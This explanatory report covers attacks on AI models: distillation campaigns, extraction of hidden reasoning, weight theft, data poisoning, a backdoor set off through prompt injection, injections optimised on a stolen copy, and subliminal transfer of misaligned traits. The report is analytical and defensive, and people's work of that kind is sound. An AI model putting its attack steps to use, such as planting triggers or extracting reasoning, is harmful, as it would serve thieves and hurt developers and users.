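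OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggested several defenses, most of which would have drawbacks for customers. A company could remove the bias option, but some developers use it to control a model's output. It could let customers use either the bias option or reported probabilities, but not both at once, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Adding noise to the scores could stop the attack but would make them less useful. A company could also add fake columns to the last layer, so that the attacker gets the wrong width.

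### Training a rival on the answers

A competitor usually cares more about what a model can do than about its exact weights. Distillation copies those abilities by training a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model. The student can learn from the text of the answers alone, so hiding the teacher's output probabilities doesn't prevent distillation. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run.

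In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all said that Chinese companies were distilling their models without permission (Uren, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026). Anthropic has published the most detail. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused Alibaba in a letter to US lawmakers, and its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gave much higher figures and named seven companies.

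| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
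| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count | |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so these companies mostly reached it through resellers known as "transfer stations", which forward customers' requests through accounts opened elsewhere. Uren describes a large grey market whose customers also include students, academics and programmers, some of whom pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. Resellers can charge so little partly because they collect free sign-up credits in bulk, share one subscription among several users and sell records of their customers' conversations to AI developers.

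According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought such records, and MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept at least some of its answers for training. The customers thought they were using a Chinese model. One request forwarded by DeepSeek contained working credentials for a Russian government database.

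The distillers particularly wanted Claude's reasoning, the text it writes while working towards an answer. Anthropic normally gives customers a summary and an encrypted reference to the full text. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into the full text in a new session. Another company tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, then ran a larger campaign using the few that worked.

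The number of exchanges is only a rough measure of how much a company copied. Anthropic attributes more than three million exchanges over ten days to Zhipu, but most of them used Claude to clean up reasoning that Zhipu had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary research and programming. The counts also cover different lengths of time, so DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks came at a faster rate than Moonshot's 23 million in three months.

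### How Anthropic traced the accounts

A single request from a distiller can look exactly like one from a data analyst. Anthropic says distillation shows up as tens of thousands of similar prompts across many accounts, all about the same few abilities. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts. Anthropic attributed campaigns to particular companies using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same activity. The metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign matched its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

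Limits on each account's usage do little against this. The June accusation against Alibaba, as Uren reports it, involved 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts over 45 days:

28,800,000 ÷ 25,000 ÷ 45 ≈ 26 exchanges per account per day

A busy programmer could easily send that many. At the peak described in the September report, more than 3,500 accounts generated nearly three million exchanges a day. That is about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, which is easier to notice. However, a distiller can lower the average by opening more accounts, and Anthropic found one network managing more than 20,000 at once.

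Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, and Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it competes with the accused companies and supports restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. US security agencies later made similar accusations in a joint advisory published in September (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and another company, StepFun. The agencies say the campaigns have been going on since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and have also targeted GPT, Gemini and Grok.

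The advisory contains at least one error. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but both came out after mid-2025 and well after R1's release early that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

### How much ability distillation transfers

Anthropic tested the value of its reasoning data by training student models on answers from Claude Opus 4.8. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that a student model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

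The student therefore scored almost nine percentage points higher with full reasoning than with summaries. Measuring its overall gain from distillation would require its score without any of Claude's answers, which the comparison doesn't include. The result suggests that summaries are a limited defence, because a student that scores 71.8% is still useful.

Anthropic also found that student models became better at dangerous biological and cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. It attributes this to general reasoning, which helps with almost any task. The teacher's refusals and separate classifiers don't transfer with this ability, so a distilled model may have much weaker safeguards. The teacher's safeguards can still limit what a distiller collects. Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's cyber abilities, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and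 switched to an older Claude model and another US company's model that it considered less protected.

It is harder to tell how much distillation contributed to the Chinese companies' finished models. The three agencies call it the core of the companies' development strategy and say DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million for a model is misleading because it excludes the cost of the data. But these companies also do their own pretraining and research. Measuring Claude's contribution to Alibaba's Qwen models would require retraining them without the copied data, which only Alibaba could do. The large volume of exchanges shows that the companies found the data worth collecting, but they might have succeeded without it.

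### Theft, breach of terms or ordinary practice?

Anthropic accepts distillation as a legitimate method but objects to covert, large-scale distillation without permission. The case for calling this theft is that a rival gets the benefit of expensive research for a small fraction of its cost. However, the original company still has its model, and the rival has taken none of its files. Copyright is also a weak basis for a claim in the United States, where the law doesn't protect machine-produced text with no human author.

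Breach of contract fits better, since Anthropic's terms forbid this use and the accused companies hid their identities. It doesn't fit every case, because a company that buys records from a reseller may never have opened an account or accepted any terms. Martindale (2026) says in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that these purchases are harder to stop than direct attacks.

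A defender of distillation could also point out that American developers trained their own models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without asking. This makes it awkward for them to argue that nobody may learn from text without permission. But the developers' own conduct doesn't excuse opening accounts with stolen credit cards or passing customers' private data to another company without telling them. Those acts would be wrong even if distillation were legal, and they are the strongest part of Anthropic's complaint.

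### What governments have done

The US government has mostly issued warnings. In April 2026 it promised to share information, help develop good practices and explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable. Uren found this underwhelming, especially because the government promised only to "explore" such measures. In June, Reuters reported that the government had planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist called the Entity List, but held off to avoid worsening relations with China.

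The September advisory recommended that US companies detect unusual accounts, share what they find and subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers. According to Martindale, China's government warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. Uren doubts that the US has enough leverage to change much, because the grey market is profitable and serves many people who are not involved in distillation.

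### Making distillation harder

Technical defences seem to have had more effect so far. In October 2026 Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collected by about 90% to 99%. 许 describes the main changes:

- New API accounts can't edit the earlier part of a conversation, which distillers had done to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Older models also can't read the reasoning of newer ones.
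- Classifiers block attempts to extract reasoning, such as requests to translate it into another language.
- Accounts that keep trying get lower usage limits, and Anthropic charges them for blocked requests.

The classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but that could still mean up to 1,000 in every million. Some developers also had to change their software. Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers. Other companies may be less willing to turn them away, and a distiller can switch to whichever good model is least protected.

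A large reduction in volume may also bring a smaller reduction in harm. If Alibaba had collected only 1% to 10% of its 151 million exchanges, it would still have had between 1.5 million and 15 million. Anthropic's research found substantial gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. The remaining data might be less valuable, since the defences protect the reasoning most strongly, but the percentage alone doesn't measure the data's value.

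The agencies recommend altering answers for suspected distillers, which amounts to using data poisoning as a defence. This could work for longer than a ban because the distiller might not notice, but the agencies report that distillers already check the quality of what they collect. Mistakenly altering an innocent customer's answer would also be worse than blocking their request, because they can complain about a refusal but may rely on a slightly wrong answer.

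Watermarks could help a company prove that another model was trained on its model's answers. The company makes its model favour certain words in a pattern that only someone with a secret key can detect. A student model trained on enough of those answers may pick up the same pattern, which the company can then test for. Watermarking doesn't prevent copying, and a distiller can weaken the pattern by having another model reword the answers.

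The most reliable protection is not to offer the model publicly. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Claude Mythos 5, which only selected customers could use. Restricting access also shuts out most legitimate customers, so it suits only a model whose abilities are dangerous enough to justify losing them.

### Stealing the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities, including those the developer never offered to the public. They can also remove its refusals and run it without the developer's classifiers, as anyone can with openly released weights. Defences against distillation don't help, because the thief doesn't need to query the model.

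In 2024 the US research organisation RAND published a framework for protecting weights. It described 38 ways to attack them, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff, and defined five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker:

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
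| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operation by a leading state agency | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

A developer can therefore be well protected against criminals and still be exposed to a foreign intelligence service. When Anthropic tightened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but explicitly excluded states that target the company with sophisticated methods. This goal is close to RAND's third level. Anthropic was describing what the measures were designed to do rather than reporting the result of a public test.

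One of those measures makes use of the size of the files. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If a developer lets only ten megabytes a second leave the computers that hold the weights, copying them takes

1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 100,000 seconds

or about 28 hours, which gives security staff time to notice. At a gigabyte a second, it would take less than 17 minutes.

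A limit like this doesn't help when someone already has permission to take a copy. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA models, and within about a week somebody posted them on a public forum. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

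## Which attacks are seen in practice, and how they combine

The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because someone posted the weights publicly. Most attacks on AI systems leave less obvious evidence. Any count of them depends on which attacks people notice and choose to report, and on what those counting accept as a case.

### Collections of cases

ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, is small and selective. It had accepted only 31 case studies in five years when it took one from the security company Trend Micro in 2025. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) gives a total of 33 as of September 2025, and MITRE (2026) credits a project called Secure AI with more than 20 new case studies.

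MITRE (2024) describes the case studies as based on real attacks or on realistic red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker, so not all of them had victims. Trend Micro's contribution, for example, describes how someone could poison a model's development pipeline through a compromised supplier. Since September 2025, ATLAS has also graded each technique by the evidence for it. The lowest grade, "feasible", means the technique has worked in research. The grades help readers separate laboratory attacks from real ones, but they don't show how often attackers use a technique. Security companies also have a reason to submit cases, since acceptance is good publicity.

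The AI Incident Database relies mostly on news stories, which anyone can submit, so it is likely to miss attacks that no journalist hears about. It also covers accidents and unfair decisions, not only attacks.

OWASP's occasional round-ups of incidents draw on online sources and direct reports, include research as well as real exploits, and aren't meant to be exhaustive (OWASP, 2025). The round-up for the second quarter of 2026 covers just six "selected cases".

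*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a much larger public dataset, has 7,725 entries drawn from all three of these collections and many other places, but not all of them record real attacks. Its compilers count a published software flaw or a convincing research demonstration as an incident. They also added an entry for each type of attack built into garak, a program that tests models for weaknesses. They had to merge duplicates because the same event often appears in several collections, so three collections that all list EchoLeak should not be counted as three independent pieces of evidence.

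### Counting the cases in two OWASP round-ups

OWASP's round-up for March to June 2025 lists 14 cases. Claw Times, an AI news site, lists the eight in the round-up for 1 January to 11 April 2026. Sorted by what mainly went wrong, they look like this:

| Main cause | 2025 round-up | 2026 round-up |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 5 | 1 |
| AI used to deceive people or attack other systems | 5 | 1 |
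| An agent's mistakes or excessive permissions | 0 | 3 |
| Ordinary security and privacy failures | 4 | 3 |
| Data poisoning | 0 | 0 |
| Model theft | 0 | 0 |

Some cases could fit in more than one row. The ordinary failures include a McDonald's hiring chatbot whose administrator password, "123456", exposed the details of up to 64 million job applicants. In the 2026 case of AI used as a weapon, attackers took about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* reports that they used Claude and ChatGPT to automate parts of the work. They may have needed jailbreaks for this, but the theft was a conventional intrusion.

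OWASP's own labels would give a different count. It tagged two of the 2025 cases as training data poisoning, though nobody in either case planted data to change how a model behaved. In one, criminals cloned bank customers' voices and stole about $25 million in Hong Kong. In the other, Sony Music had more than 75,000 AI-generated imitations of its artists removed from streaming services. A third case has both "jailbreak" and "tool poisoning" in its title, but the attackers hid instructions in the descriptions of tools that an agent could use, which is indirect prompt injection.

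With so few cases, the drop from five injections to one could easily come from the editors' choices. The zeros for model theft clearly understate how often it happens. The second round-up covers February 2026, when Anthropic made its first accusations of large-scale distillation, but its eight cases don't include them. Individual jailbreaks are missing because they are too common to be news.

Investigators who work for victims see cases that never reach the press. According to *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026), a report by Google and its incident-response company Mandiant describes attackers exploiting AI agents, supply chains, prompt injection and weak access controls. This broadly matches the round-ups, but Mandiant's clients are organisations that suspected a breach and could afford specialists. A survey that asked a random sample of organisations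 the same questions every year would be better evidence, if those organisations could recognise an attack on a model.

### Has anyone poisoned a production model?

Nobody has publicly documented a case in which outsiders harmed a production language model's users by poisoning its pretraining data. Claims to the contrary usually rest on a broad definition of poisoning. *Data poisoning*, a guide from the security company Vectra AI, states that the threat "is no longer theoretical" and gives two examples. One is the malware in the fake Privacy Filter repository on Hugging Face, which attacked people's computers without altering any training data. The other is the vaccine misinformation experiment by Alber and colleagues, who poisoned their own models.

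The nearest to a real case of data poisoning is the text that Pliny the Liberator put in public code repositories. The text later helped users get round DeepSeek R1's safety rules. If the model learned it in training, one person with no special access changed a widely used product. But the text might have worked as an ordinary jailbreak even on a model that had never seen it. To find out, researchers would need to test it on a copy of R1 trained without those repositories. The people who used the text also wanted its effect, so they weren't victims as a company with a sabotaged coding assistant would be.

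Common Crawl and FineWeb contain the output of protest tools, so poisoned data has reached training sets. But there is no evidence that a production model learned something harmful from it.

### Two explanations for the low count

Poisoning may simply be rare because other attacks pay better. For a planted backdoor to pay off, several things have to happen:

P(success) = P(survives curation) × P(model learns it) × P(survives post-training) × P(a victim meets the trigger)

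If each chance were 30%, the whole attack would work less than 1% of the time. The attacker would also wait months for the result, whereas someone who sends an AI assistant a malicious email can try a new wording the same day. A thief who wants money has little reason to choose the slower method.

The other explanation is that poisoning happens but nobody sees it. A case becomes public only if

r = P(someone uses the backdoor) × P(the victim notices) × P(an investigator traces it to training data) × P(someone publishes it)

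Here r is the share of successful attacks that ever become known. If these chances were also 30% each, r would be about 0.8%. An unsafe line of code from a backdoored assistant looks just like an honest mistake, so the third chance may be much lower than 30%.

The absence of known cases is good evidence that successful attacks are rare only if such attacks often come to light. If N attacks have succeeded and each comes to light independently with probability r, the chance of hearing about none of them is (1 − r)^N, which drops below 5% when N reaches roughly 3/r. If one attack in ten comes to light, hearing of none is good evidence that fewer than about 30 have succeeded. If only one in a hundred does, there could have been nearly 300. Nobody has measured r, so the absence of known cases puts only a very loose limit on the number of successful attacks.

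The first explanation is more convincing for ordinary criminals, who need income and already have quicker ways to get it. It is weaker for an intelligence service, which can wait for years and would want the backdoor to stay hidden. But such a service can often steal a password instead, so its patience alone isn't evidence that it has poisoned anything.

### What would tell them apart

Developers could measure part of r by having one team plant 50 harmless backdoors in the company's models without telling the team responsible for finding them. If the second team found 45, its failure to find any real backdoors would suggest that there were few to find. If it found only two, that failure would be almost no evidence of this. The result would apply only to backdoors like the planted ones, and a clever attacker might build a different kind.

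A backdoor stays in the weights of every copy of a model, so investigators can also look for evidence of poisoning by rescanning models released years ago whenever scanners improve. They can search archived training sets too, looking for groups of documents that link the same odd string or situation to the same behaviour. If repeated searches using methods known to work found nothing, that would be evidence that poisoning is rare.

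Attackers leave records too. If the police seized a computer containing a list of planted pages, or a criminal forum began selling access to a backdoor in a well-known model, the second explanation would look much stronger. A long absence of such sales would suggest that criminals don't think poisoning is worth the effort, but it would be weak evidence about governments.

Finally, an attacker gains from a backdoor only by using it. If many models already contain working backdoors, some should come to light as attackers use them. Each year without a case counts slightly in favour of the first explanation.

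### The Binance theft

In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Binance says the theft involved a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of the company's own AI tools (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*).

The interview was a confidence trick, and the tampered developer tool was a software supply-chain attack. The word "hijacked" could describe two kinds of attack on the AI tool. The hackers could have planted text for it to read, which would be prompt injection, or they could have taken over an employee's computer or account and given the AI tool orders as that employee. The second is more likely, because the interview and the tampered software would already have given them a way in.

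Binance's repairs also suggest that the model did what an apparently authorised user asked, and that the weakness lay in how much the tool was allowed to do, which OWASP would call excessive agency. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* that Binance rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials connected with the affected engineers. Those steps shut out an intruder who is using stolen accounts, but they wouldn't repair a poisoned model. A hidden instruction could still have played some part.

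It is harder to tell how much the AI tool contributed. The headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames staff who let AI write software for them. That gives too little weight to the months of preparation and the sham interviews. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a cybersecurity expert describes the company's AI tools as one part of the attack and also points to the risk from fake interviews.

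An investigator would have to work out what the hackers could have reached with the same engineers' accounts and no AI to know whether the AI tool was essential. They might still have reached the money, but more slowly or with a greater chance of being caught. The $6.3 billion is the loss from the whole operation, so it can't be used as an estimate of the damage done by attacks on AI.

### Setting off a backdoor by prompt injection

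The Binance hackers combined a trick on a person with two attacks on software. Attackers could also combine the main attacks on models, although the evidence for this comes from experiments. A backdoor and a prompt injection would fit together like this:

1. The attacker publishes pages that connect a rare string with a harmful command.
2. A developer collects the pages, trains a model on them and sells an agent based on it.
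3. The attacker puts the string in an email or bug report that a chosen victim's agent will read.
4. The string sets off the backdoor, and the agent runs the command.

The attacker can choose the victim and the moment, which isn't possible with a trigger that appears by chance. The email also needs no instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions to an AI system would find only a few strange characters.

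The combined attack fails if either the poisoning or the injection fails. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, a planted string set off the backdoor far less reliably than a company name already in the victim's file paths. An attacker who can get text in front of an agent might do just as well with an ordinary injection, which doesn't require a poisoned model. The combination makes most sense against agents trained to ignore injected instructions, because that training may not cover a string that doesn't look like an instruction.

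Defenders need to block only one step of the attack. Limiting which programs an agent may run would block the last step, and a design like CaMeL should keep the string away from the model that plans the work.

### Practising on a stolen copy

Someone who has copied a model can use the copy to prepare attacks on the original. With the weights, an attacker can search for a text x that solves

maximise over x: P_copy( harmful action | ordinary document + x )

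With the weights, the attacker can calculate which changes to x are likely to raise this probability most, instead of guessing. The attacker runs the search on their own computers and sends only the finished text to the original model.

If the copy is exact, the text should affect the original model in the same way, although the developer's separate classifiers may still block it. A distilled copy only imitates the original, so some attacks that work on the copy will fail on the original. If 5% succeed, the attacker needs about 20 attempts on average to get one success, which is few enough to escape notice.

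Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't need to jailbreak the original, because they can remove the refusals from their own copy. The original is still worth attacking because other people have connected it to things such as their email, files and bank accounts, so theft is more useful for preparing a prompt injection than a jailbreak. A poisoner could also fine-tune the stolen copy on different planted documents to see which ones leave a lasting backdoor, instead of waiting for the developer's next training run.

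### Traits that pass from one model to another

A student model trained on a teacher model's answers learns whatever those answers show, so if the teacher keeps recommending one brand, the student probably will too. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found that a student can also pick up a trait that doesn't appear in the answers.

Researchers gave a teacher model a trait, for example by telling it that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only outputs that consisted entirely of numbers in the right format, and fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of these. When asked for its favourite animal, the student, GPT-4.1 nano, chose the owl about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards. Training on numbers from a teacher without the trait had no such effect.

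Harmful traits can be passed on too. Cloud and colleagues made another teacher misbehave by fine-tuning it on insecure code, then removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for students of a normal teacher.

This generally worked only when teacher and student started from the same model. GPT-4.1 nano didn't pass its preferences to Qwen2.5-7B, for instance. A simplified version of the mathematics shows why. Let θ be the shared starting weights and θ + T the teacher's weights, so that T is the change that gave the teacher its trait. On any set of prompts, this changes the teacher's outputs by approximately J·T, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. The student starts at θ and takes a small step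 S to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. If the training measures the gap by squared error, then for a small positive step size η

S = η · Jᵀ · J · T

and the overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

S · T = η · |J · T|² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, whatever the prompts are about. Copying the teacher's numbers therefore pulls the student towards the weights that also produce the preference for owls. A student that starts from different weights has a different J, so the result no longer follows.

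The argument covers only one small step, and guarantees only that the student won't move away from the teacher, not how strong the effect will be. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. That leaves some doubt about whether LoRA explains the GPT results, which were among the most reliable. If the paper is right, developers who train all of a model's weights face less risk from this effect.

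This mechanism requires a shared starting point, which also limits its relevance to model theft. The Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude do their own pretraining, so their models start from different weights. Those models could copy habits that are visible in Claude's answers, but shouldn't inherit hidden ones this way.

A backdoor would also be hard to pass on this way. The pull on the student depends on J·T, the difference that the teacher's trait makes to its outputs on the prompts used for copying. A well-made backdoor changes almost nothing when the trigger is absent, so the pull should be very small. By contrast, Cloud and colleagues tested preferences and general misbehaviour, which can affect a model's output on any subject.

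The people most exposed are probably those who fine-tune popular open models on data that someone else generated with a version of the same model. An attacker could give one version a bias, use that version to generate harmless-looking exercises, and publish them. Reading or filtering the exercises wouldn't reveal the bias, because no single example contains it. Developers can reduce this risk by using data generated by a model from a different family than the one they are fine-tuning.
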